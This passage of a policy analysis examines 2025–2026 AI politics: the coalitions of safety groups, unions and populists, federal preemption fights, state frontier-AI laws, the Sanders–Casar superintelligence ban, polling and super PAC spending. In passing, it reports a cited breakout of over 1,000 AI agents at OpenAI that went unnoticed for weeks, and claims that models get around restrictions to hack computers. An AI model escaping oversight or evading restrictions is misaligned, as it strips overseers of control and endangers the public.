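In his speech, Sanders gave the standard reply, that regulating AI is neither a progressive nor a conservative issue. Demand Progress similarly says that everyone worried about AI is on the same side, whatever their reasons. On this view, the allies need to agree only about AI. There are precedents. In 1993 American unions, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader and the conservative Pat Buchanan all fought the North American Free Trade Agreement, though they disagreed about almost everything else. They lost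 in the House by 234 votes to 200. Nader has now signed the declaration with Bannon.

The reply is persuasive for votes in Congress, because a bill needs a majority and Blackburn's vote counts as much as anyone's. Kishore offers no evidence that the event weakened opposition to Trump, and Sanders insulted the president from the stage. The World Socialist Web Site is also hostile to union leaders in general, so it would probably have objected to a more moderate guest list.

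But sharing a stage to win votes also lends credibility to the people on it. Kishore reports that Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, introduced Sanders and Bannon in nearly identical terms, and praised Sanders for his courage in speaking truth to power. Union leaders could have lobbied Blackburn in her office without publicly adding to her credibility. Many of their members are immigrants, who have more to lose from her other policies than a safety researcher does. Appearing together can therefore harm some groups more than others, and a safety group that organises such an event should expect some allies to decline.

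Bannon's call for executive action is another problem for the single-issue reply. Trump used an executive order in December 2025 to attack state AI laws. If he gained broad authority to stop AI projects, he could also choose which companies to spare, and his opponents on the left would have helped him get that authority. They can't set aside their views about Trump when the proposal would give him more power. Legislation would make the alliance easier to defend, because Sanders and a Republican such as Blackburn could each check before voting who would get which powers.

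## Which laws have they won or lost together?

The movements critical of AI won their biggest joint victory on 1 July 2025, when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Opposing the moratorium together was fairly easy because each group had state laws it wanted to keep or pass, so none had to adopt another's priorities. Passing a law together is harder, because some groups have to spend time and favours on a clause that mainly helps an ally.

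### The 99 to 1 vote

The moratorium first appeared in the House of Representatives in May 2025, as a short provision in a huge budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws, including those already passed, for ten years, as The Washington Post's *A dangerous plan to win the AI race is circulating* warned. A budget bill suited the moratorium's supporters because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. The House passed its version of the bill by 215 to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known it contained the moratorium.

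In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, so states that regulated AI would risk losing funds. Demand Progress organised a letter against the moratorium from 141 organisations, including the Economic Policy Institute and a union of Google workers. The Teamsters lobbied senators against it, as did safety groups such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation. Forty attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also objected, and Steve Bannon campaigned against it on his broadcasts.

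Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the pivotal senator. Her state, home to Nashville's music industry, had passed a law in 2024 to protect performers' voices from AI imitation. Two days before the vote, she agreed a compromise with Cruz that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child safety and performers' likenesses. Critics pointed out that even exempt laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day and led the amendment to remove the moratorium.

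The final margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted to remove his own proposal once it was clearly going to lose. If all 47 senators in the Democratic caucus opposed the moratorium, four Republicans had to join them to make a majority of 51.

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the policy writer Leicht attributes the result to genuine popular opposition, which Bannon and Blackburn brought to the Senate, and says PauseAI's part "paled dramatically in comparison". He was arguing against building a popular safety movement, so a small role for PauseAI suits his case, but he is probably right. Unions and left-wing groups had little influence over the Republicans whose votes were in doubt, and most Democrats needed no persuading. Musicians and child-welfare groups have a stronger claim to credit, since Cruz had offered to exempt their laws and Blackburn decided the offer wasn't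 good enough.

### Later attempts offered more in return

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to pass preemption, this time through the annual defence bill. That bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, which gave Democrats, and therefore unions and liberal groups, much more power to block it. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, gave up on the idea in early December. According to the workers' letter that the Economic Policy Institute published in 2026, the industry, its investors and its lobbyists spent hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025 pressing Congress to stop states from making AI laws. The signatories are not neutral, but if they are even roughly right, that spending achieved very little.

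President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 then created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states and told the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, or persuade Congress to pass a new statute. EPIC, a privacy group, has fought every federal preemption move since the order and holds that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). New York, Illinois and California all enacted significant AI laws in the ten months after the order, although the threat of a lawsuit may have discouraged smaller states from doing the same.

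In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a national law, which the workers' letter said would severely curtail the states. Members of Congress then began offering the industry's critics concessions in exchange for giving up state laws.

| Attempt | What would happen to state laws | What critics of AI would get | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, May–July 2025 | No enforcement for ten years | Almost nothing, then exemptions for some state laws | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
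| Defence bill, autumn 2025 | A national override | No settled offer | Leaders dropped it |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and lost funds | Exemptions in a future national law | In force, but cannot repeal laws |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Three-year freeze on laws about AI development | Audits of frontier companies twice a year | House Democrats rejected the draft |

Blackburn also drafted a national law whose full name includes the aim of ending "regulatory interstate chaos", so her vote in 2025 did not commit her to defending state laws permanently. The Office of Sen. Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes a duty of care for AI developers, which child-welfare groups have long wanted, and quarterly company reports on layoffs caused by AI, which unions could use in bargaining.

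The most instructive of these offers is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft published on 4 June by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Safety advocates want such audits, but the bill would also have frozen state laws on developing AI, so it would have hit their own state laws hardest. States could presumably still have regulated how employers use AI, which is what unions care about most.

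House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group also complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". The offer failed even with the people best placed to accept it, but it may have failed because it was too weak, not because they would refuse any such exchange.

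By early December 2026 Congress had still not overridden state AI laws. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). A Democratic majority could write a much stronger frontier law than Obernolte and Trahan did, and companies would surely ask for preemption of state laws in return. The safety groups that signed the workers' letter agreed that states should stay free to go further than federal law, but they would find that position much harder to hold if it meant losing a federal law on catastrophic risk.

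### Four bills in California

California is a better test of whether the allies help one another, because its legislature has considered safety, workers' and children's bills in quick succession. An outside organisation there can "sponsor" a bill, meaning it brings the idea to a legislator, helps draft the text and leads the lobbying. Sponsorship is a much bigger commitment than joining a list of supporters.

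| Bill | Main purpose | Sponsors | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Safety plans, a way to shut models down, and liability for catastrophic harm | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, Encode | Veto in September 2024 |
| SB 53 (2025) | Published safety plans, incident reports, whistle-blower protection | Encode, Economic Security California Action, Secure AI Project | Signed in September 2025 |
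| SB 7 (2025) | Notice of automated management, and no dismissal by software alone | California Federation of Labor Unions | Veto in October 2025; a new version, SB 947, in 2026 |
| AB 1064 (2025) | Keep minors away from chatbots likely to harm them | Common Sense Media | Veto in October 2025; Adam's Law followed in 2026 |

The two safety bills shared sponsors, but none of them sponsored the workers' bill or the children's bill. The safety sponsors were a mixed group, though. Economic Security California Action campaigns mainly against economic inequality, and Encode also works on children's safety.

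Some groups have lobbied for their allies' bills. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the feminist National Organization for Women both asked Governor Newsom to sign the AI safety bill SB 1047. He vetoed it, saying that a law aimed only at the largest models could give people a false sense of security. Twelve days earlier, he had signed two bills on digital replicas of performers that SAG-AFTRA wanted for its own members.

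The winners changed the following year. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Two weeks later, he vetoed SB 7 and AB 1064 on the same day. He thought SB 7's notice rules would cover even harmless software, and he feared AB 1064 would amount to banning chatbots for minors. The children's campaigners won in 2026. This sequence shows how a governor can satisfy one movement at a time, and a group that has just won its own bill has less reason to fight over an ally's veto. There is no sign that Newsom planned it, and his reasons for the two vetoes were different.

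The California Chamber of Commerce lobbied against all four bills. Its members had most to lose from SB 7, because a law on automated management applies to every hospital, warehouse and shop that schedules staff with software, while a safety law for frontier models applies to a handful of companies. Unions therefore face many more opponents than safety advocates do and would gain more from an ally's help. TechEquity, which leads the coalition that Bracy describes, backed SB 7, but its members already include unions.

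SB 53 also passed partly because it required less than SB 1047. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, left out the shutdown requirement and most of the liability, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. SB 53 overlaps a little with what unions want. The AFL-CIO asks for whistle-blower protection for any worker who reports that AI is causing harm. SB 53 protects staff at frontier companies who report catastrophic dangers, but it doesn't cover a nurse who thinks the hospital's software is endangering patients.

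### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, a frontier safety law, is a clearer case of one movement helping another. Legislators passed it in June 2025. That December, while Governor Kathy Hochul was negotiating changes to it, more than 150 parents wrote to ask her to sign it unchanged. Some of them had lost children after harm from chatbots or social media. The bill was about disasters, not companion chatbots, so these parents were using their moral authority to support the safety advocates' main concern.

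The parents helped to save the bill, which Hochul signed that month, but she got many of the changes she wanted. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. From January 2027, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, as The Paypers explains in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California gives developers 15 days to report such incidents.

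Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor who can inspect a frontier model for catastrophic faults could in principle also do some of the testing the AFL-CIO wants, such as checking how the model treats job applicants. But unions would have to get this testing written into the auditor's instructions, because the law targets frontier developers, not the employers who buy from them.

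Actors and parents have lobbied for specific safety bills. It is harder to find a safety group that has lobbied for a specific labour bill such as SB 7. The closest equivalent is the workers' letter to Congress, which endorsed no bill. Safety groups could change this with a few meetings with legislators, which would cost far less than a campaign, and unions would have reason to remember the help.

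### Europe's digital omnibus

European unions and civil-society groups have mostly been defending an existing law. The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include software used to hire workers, allocate their tasks or monitor them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package that would loosen several digital laws and delay most of these high-risk rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Shortly before its publication, 127 civil-society organisations and trade unions had jointly asked the Commission to stop.

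They did not prevent the delay, which negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments agreed to in May 2026. The outcome differed from the Senate vote partly because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late, so even politicians who supported the AI Act could accept more time. The European campaign also had no one with Bannon's audience on the right. Safety advocates had less at stake, because the Act's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models had started to apply in August 2025 and the omnibus left them largely unchanged.

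In Britain the more prominent proposal is a ban on superintelligence. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, one supporter told fellow lawmakers that such a system would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". The supporter argued on grounds of national security and sovereignty, and borrowed the Brexit slogan "take back control". The campaign group ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

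### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most ambitious American bill comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It has four main parts:

- **A permanent ban on superintelligence.** It covers AI that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and AI able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.
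- **A ban on warning signs.** Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits, even inside a company.
- **A temporary pause.** Work on systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations would stop at once.
- **A Department of Artificial Intelligence.** It would write safety rules, and companies would need its charter to build or sell advanced AI.

The six traits include an AI's ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people, or change its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution. The sponsors compare the prison terms with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

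The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* justifies the legislation by citing July's breakout of more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI, which the company took nearly two weeks to notice. The announcement also says that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have each promised to stop or delay development if their models became too dangerous, but that none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise.

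Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence during September. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could have used that wording to make a case against several models already on sale. The bill they introduced covers systems that exceed human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). That is a higher bar, but a court would still have to decide what counts as a domain, and lawyers would dispute whether the definition covers models that prove famous conjectures but fail at routine research work.

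The pause's fixed threshold of 10^25 operations is also a problem. By common estimates, GPT-4 was already above it in 2023. The EU uses the same figure, but only to decide which models carry extra duties, and California's SB 53 starts at ten times as much. A year before the bill, Leicht warned that a movement built around such a threshold would find it unworkable because the way companies build dangerous systems keeps changing. A fixed threshold covers old, fairly harmless models and can miss a newer one that does more with less computing.

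The pause would also last until the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A Congress that disliked AI could prolong the pause by withholding money, and a president who liked AI could shorten it by filling the posts quickly and writing weak rules. Trump would make the first appointments if the bill became law before 2029.

### Would it outlaw AI that already exists?

Del Schlangen argues in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that the ban on precursor traits would make present-day AI illegal. Reason is a libertarian magazine that opposes most regulation, but the argument rests on the bill's wording. One of the six traits is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, they said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can hack into computers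 by getting around restrictions, which is another listed trait. If the sponsors are right, the leading companies would be breaking the law on the day it took effect.

"Greatly accelerate" is arguably a high standard, and it is debatable whether the doubling of progress that METR estimates at Anthropic would meet it. But Schlangen points out that "automate" has no such qualifier, so a company whose models automate research at a modest pace would still be covered. The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Because the ban extends to possession, it could also reach people who have only downloaded a capable model that its developer gives away.

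Casar says the bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs. The sponsors' summary also says the department would supervise the "removal" of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that they expect companies to repair their models rather than shut down. They could make this explicit in the bill by giving companies time to fix or surrender existing systems before anyone faces prosecution. As the bill stands, Schlangen's objection is largely correct. People who think current systems are already too dangerous may want the bill to outlaw them, but if that is the aim, the sponsors should tell voters who use those systems every day.

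### Who supports the ban?

The supporters named when the bill appeared were individuals. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. Scholz thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. Their support makes it harder to dismiss the bill as the work of people who don't understand the technology, but individual employees can't win votes in Congress as a large union might.

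Even some safety advocates had reservations about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but called for "a more measured approach". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models, wants an AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, perhaps of several years. But Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes a permanent ban by America alone. He was responding to the September announcement. The sponsors later narrowed their definition, but that doesn't address his objection to permanence. They also tell the government to seek international agreements, but the domestic ban would not depend on them.

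ITIF (2026), the think tank that wants more data centres, objects to the whole idea because more capable AI could speed up medicine and lower families' costs. Cheaper goods would not compensate for a catastrophe, so this argument is weak against anyone who expects one. It is stronger for people who doubt that superintelligence is possible, because they would be giving up real benefits to prevent something they don't expect.

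The bill also offers unions very little. The sponsors' summary doesn't mention layoffs, bargaining or surveillance at work. Sanders has put his economic demands in separate legislation, including a June bill for a public wealth fund financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. Separate bills are easier to explain, and each can attract its own majority. But a union that supports the ban has no guarantee that the ban's other supporters will then vote for the fund.

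In a November interview, Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thought might win some Republican votes. Three weeks later Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, so the narrower bill may have a better chance of winning a large union's support. It would first need to define the term, which the September bill uses once without defining it. Dario Amodei's proposed waiting period between models avoids some of that difficulty, because an inspector can check a date more easily than a degree of automation.

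The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Sanders and Casar would then have to reintroduce it, and could rewrite the list of traits and ask unions what they would need in return for their support. Even a Democratic Congress would probably have to overcome a veto, since Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence wins and that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

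## What did voters and campaign money do in 2026?

In some polls, most Americans support a ban on superintelligence, but a senator voting on it will also want to know how many people would choose a candidate because of it. Pollsters asked both kinds of question in 2026 and got very different answers. Gage notes that that year's general election was also the first to test political money from the AI industry and its critics.

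### What people agree with

The most detailed poll of the allies' shared demands comes from the Future of Life Institute, which circulated those demands. Its *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) describes an online survey of 1,004 likely voters, conducted on 19 and 20 February, that asked them to choose between opposing statements. In the broadest pair, one statement described AI that serves people, with humans in charge, limits on concentrated power, protection for children, strong privacy rights and accountable companies. The other described fast progress without heavy rules, where safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works. Respondents preferred the first statement by 80% to 10%, and Trump voters preferred it by 73% to 14%.

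Pollsters often use pairs of statements because people tend to agree with any reasonable statement they read on its own. But the method works only if both statements are written fairly. The first statement here combined at least five popular ideas, so anyone who cared about child safety or privacy had a reason to choose it, whatever they thought about the speed of AI development. As the institute describes them, neither statement mentioned a downside, such as slower medical research or a Chinese lead in AI.

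The institute also asked people to rate single principles. The declaration's conditional ban on superintelligence won by 69% to 9%. The margin of error was 4.7 points either way, which is wide for a sample of this size, probably because the institute weighted the answers heavily. Chance can't explain a 60-point lead, but the wording might explain some of it, because the condition makes opponents seem to favour building something before scientists think it is safe.

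Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) reports that in an October CNBC poll, nearly 55% of people who identify with Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and 27% wanted a pause. These figures aren't directly comparable with the institute's, because MAGA supporters are only some of Trump's voters and the polls were eight months apart. But CNBC let people choose regulation and progress together, while the institute's broadest pair of options made them choose between the two.

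Results also depend on whether pollsters ask people to rate a danger or compare it with others. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group in a 2025 poll by Seismic, a foundation that later signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Yet in a Politico poll of September 2026, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) adds that 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Harris voters thought it almost certain.

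The alarming news of 2026 may have changed some minds between the two polls. But both results could be true even if nobody changed their mind, because someone can think extinction is quite possible and still worry more about losing a job. Safety advocates can fairly say that most people share their concern to some degree, but they can't assume that people will put it first.

### What people vote on

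A person can agree with all 33 principles in the declaration and still vote based on food prices. Pollsters therefore have to ask about voting to find out whether AI affected it, and in these polls too, the wording of the questions changed the answers.

In NBC News's exit poll, the one most people quote, 23% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial factor in their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor, a total of 56% (Lundry, *Data Center Doldrums*, 2026). Lundry paraphrases the question as being about "AI and data centers", but Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) has "AI data centers", which would leave out every other concern about AI. Voters could name as many factors as they liked, and 90% named government corruption, 89% the cost of living and 74% the war in Iran.

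The Associated Press got a similar result when it surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). About one in four called AI data centres crucial.

The share of voters who say data centres influenced their vote depends heavily on how the question is asked. Just before the election, the polling firm TrueDot ran an OpenAI-funded survey of 1,952 registered voters, split at random into two groups. It asked the first group how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It asked the second group whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only then how much, and 33% reported an influence. The groups were alike, so nearly all of the 24-point gap must come from the wording. OpenAI would presumably prefer a low figure, but the random split makes the comparison hard to dismiss.

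| What pollsters asked, in paraphrase | Result |
|---|---|
| How much did candidates' positions on data centres influence your vote? (TrueDot, first group) | 57% a lot or some |
| How big a factor were AI and data centres in your vote? (NBC exit poll) | 56% crucial or major |
| Did those positions influence your vote at all, and how much? (TrueDot, second group) | 33% reported an influence |
| How important were AI data centres to your vote? (AP Voter Poll) | About 25% crucial |
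| What is the most important issue facing the country? (NBC, October) | 3% AI data centres |
| What was the most important issue in your vote? (TrueDot) | 3% data centres, 14th of 15 issues |

The Republican polling firm Cygnal found an even lower figure. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, said only 1% named AI as the issue that drove their vote (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Voters can want a law on an issue that didn't decide their vote, so a politician who passes one may please many people without gaining many votes.

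Lundry, who tracked every local data-centre measure on the ballot, thinks voters were mainly angry about the cost of living, and that data centres were the visible part of that problem. In TrueDot's survey, 23% of respondents named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centres, and 15% named harm from AI. The near-sweep of local measures against data centres is therefore weak evidence of support for the safety advocates' programme.

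### Who paid for the campaigns?

Four networks did most of the spending on AI, and they wanted different things.

**Leading the Future**, the industry's network, supports candidates in both parties who favour light regulation and federal preemption. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes a second aim, to punish legislators who push for state rules. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million, according to Gage. The model for the network was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that helped elect more than 50 candidates in 2024, according to GZERO Media.

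**Public First** is the safety advocates' network. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's non-profit arm, Public First Action, and Dario Amodei and several Anthropic researchers gave to its super PACs. One super PAC supports Democrats and another Republicans, because the network wants both parties to back binding rules for frontier companies.

**Guardrails Alliance** belongs to the AI populists. Its donors include the AFT, the American Association of University Professors and employees of AI companies. It spends against candidates the AI industry supports, including Democrats, according to *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026). In October, a group called Guardrails Action warned politicians that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety rules, according to *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*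 (Gold, 2026).

**Tomorrow Together** has similar aims but closer ties to the Democratic Party. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, leads it with Karthik Ganapathy. Gage says populists of this kind want Democrats to become the party that stands up to the industry's money.

By 6 November, federal filings showed that AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million, of which $44.4 million came from safety and populist groups and $27.9 million from the industry's side. The industry's side spent less even though Leading the Future had launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million behind it. Hashim and Irwin (2026) found in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the network reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026.

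Leading the Future finished the campaign with more than $20 million unspent, so it chose not to match its opponents. It also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to an Intercept investigation summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

Cryptocurrency groups spent about $170 million, far more than either side, White (2026) calculates in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. Many reports combine crypto and AI spending, which makes AI spending look much larger than it was.

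### The fight over Alex Bores

The two largest networks spent most of their money on primaries, in which voters choose each party's candidate. The Intercept counted $50.7 million, including $21.3 million spent on Alex Bores, who was running for the Democratic nomination for a Manhattan seat. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had written the state's RAISE Act.

Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores, and safety groups spent $19 million for him, according to Fortune (2026). The Intercept gives a lower figure for the safety groups, probably because it leaves out smaller ones. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who got 39% of the vote. In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI companies that he "won't be taking my cues from either of you".

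Safety groups outspent the industry by more than two to one, but Bores still lost. Their supporters can argue that he did far better than anyone expected. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him. Encode campaigns for the kind of law Bores wrote, so Calvin has a reason to present the defeat favourably. Bores said the spending drew attention to AI.

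The industry got little from its victory either. The Leading the Future network opposed Bores, the author of a safety law, and helped elect Lasher, who may do more damage to its donors' plans because he supports a moratorium on data centres and Bores does not. Encode AI quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who was about to join OpenAI, as writing that one could reasonably argue the network should have supported Bores.

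### Who won in November?

Leading the Future chose three competitive races in the general election and lost all of them. The most expensive was in South Carolina, where it supported the Republican senator Darline Graham. Federal filings show it spent $3.2 million on her, while press reports put the figure at up to $4.8 million. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", as quoted in Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

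Public First also had mixed results. The Democrats it backed won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53 and is now going to Congress, but most of the Republicans it backed lost.

Gage credits the populists with defeating all 11 of their targets. That count includes Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice, because both populist groups opposed him, so the targets were ten people, nine of them Republicans.

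| Candidates Gage names | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by Public First | 4 won | 1 won, 4 lost |
| Supported by Leading the Future outside safe seats | 1 won | 3 lost |
| Opposed by Guardrails Alliance or Tomorrow Together | 1 lost | 9 lost |

The table includes 15 different Republicans, two of whom appear in both of the last two rows. Fourteen of the 15 lost, whichever side of the AI debate had spent money on them. A candidate's party was a much better predictor of the result than the source of the AI money.

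In one Florida race, Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First supported his Republican opponent, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won, but that result alone doesn't show that voters prefer the industry's candidates.

Overall success rates are even less useful. CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries by the summer. White gives the example of Fairshake, which boasted of a 92% success rate. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A super PAC can achieve a high success rate by giving modest sums to candidates who are going to win anyway, and those candidates may also be grateful for the support.

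### Did AI decide any races?

Many commentators thought opposition to data centres affected the 2026 midterms. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, wrote that it helped shape key races. *Reason*, a magazine that favours data centres, concluded that voters had punished President Trump's party for supporting them.

Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, which makes it hard to judge how much advertisements about AI mattered. Trump was unpopular on almost everything, and in such a year most vulnerable Republicans would have been in trouble without those advertisements. Jimmy Gomez of California, the Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed, is the only target whose defeat a Democratic wave can't explain, and one race is weak evidence that the advertisements worked.

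Ohio is probably the best evidence that opposition to data centres affected a race. Sherrod Brown beat Husted for a Senate seat by about five points after calling him "the face of data centers in Ohio". The cryptocurrency industry had spent $64 million to keep Brown out. Lundry cites a Republican memo from August that reportedly described data centres as "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". Republican strategists had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem to one another.

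Whether data centres could explain Brown's five-point gain depends on which poll we believe. Each voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so Brown needed about 2.5% of Ohio's voters to switch. If data centres mattered only to the 3% who named them as the top issue, more than four in five of those people would have had to switch because of data centres. That is hard to believe, since many would have voted for a Democrat anyway. But if data centres influenced the 33% in TrueDot's second group, about one in thirteen of that group would have been enough. These are national figures and may not fit Ohio.

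Newsweek scored every member of Congress on their AI record. Its *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the day after the election were AI "boosters", and concluded that boosters were the most likely to lose. That conclusion depends on how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters. If about 87% of them were, boosters were no more likely to lose than other House Republicans.

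However, Reason reports an analysis of advertising data in which Democrats who emphasised data centres tended to do worse than those who did not. This is the nearest thing to a comparison between races. The magazine suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, so Democrats could no longer stand out by opposing them. Another likely explanation is that these Democrats were running in harder places from the start, since campaigns advertise most where they expect a close result.

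A fair test would match districts that voted the same way in 2024 and had similar candidates, to see whether Democrats gained more where data centres or AI money featured heavily. Nobody appears to have published one, so consultants in both parties can still interpret the results to support what they already wanted to argue.

Democrats behaved as though the issue helped them. Candidates and groups spent $311 million on advertisements that mentioned AI data centres, and Democrats paid for $234 million of it. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports these figures from the campaign group Climate Power. The $311 million is more than four times what the AI super PACs spent, but many of the advertisements it paid for were probably mostly about something else, such as electricity bills.

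Climate Power also paid for a poll in which voters in battleground districts preferred Democrats on data centres by 21 points, up from no lead in August. A preference on one issue doesn't show that anyone changed their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republican voters opposed a data centre in their area but still voted predominantly for Republicans.

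Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) say in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that people did not vote on AI alone, but that it touched on issues that did decide votes, such as the economy, corruption and a feeling that government serves the wealthy. That helps critics who object to the industry's power more than it helps those who fear superintelligence. Andrews, for example, ran advertisements in South Carolina accusing Graham of caring more about the president's data centre than about the cost of living.

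### Whose money can the allies accept?

Anthropic's $40 million gift to Public First nearly equals the total that the safety and populist super PACs had reported spending by 6 November. Public First may not have spent all of it on elections, but without Anthropic the critics of the AI industry would have had far less money. Relying on that money is embarrassing for an alliance that campaigns against the political power of AI companies.

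Objections come from the right and the left. Crozier (2026) complains in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that organisations warning the public about AI depend on Anthropic's allies. The Trump administration has attacked effective altruism for promoting "doom", as Forlini (2026) describes in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. On the left, a former Biden official said, "they think EAs are the devil", according to Transformer. Some of these objections are convenient for people who oppose any regulation. The administration's critics say its attack distracts from the public's growing concern.

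But some safety researchers understand the suspicion. Daniel Filan, who works at METR, compared the situation with oil. If people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three largest oil companies, he said, you might think something was going wrong. Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, pointed out that outsiders can't easily tell sincere concern from a desire for power when both lead people to raise money and make deals in private.

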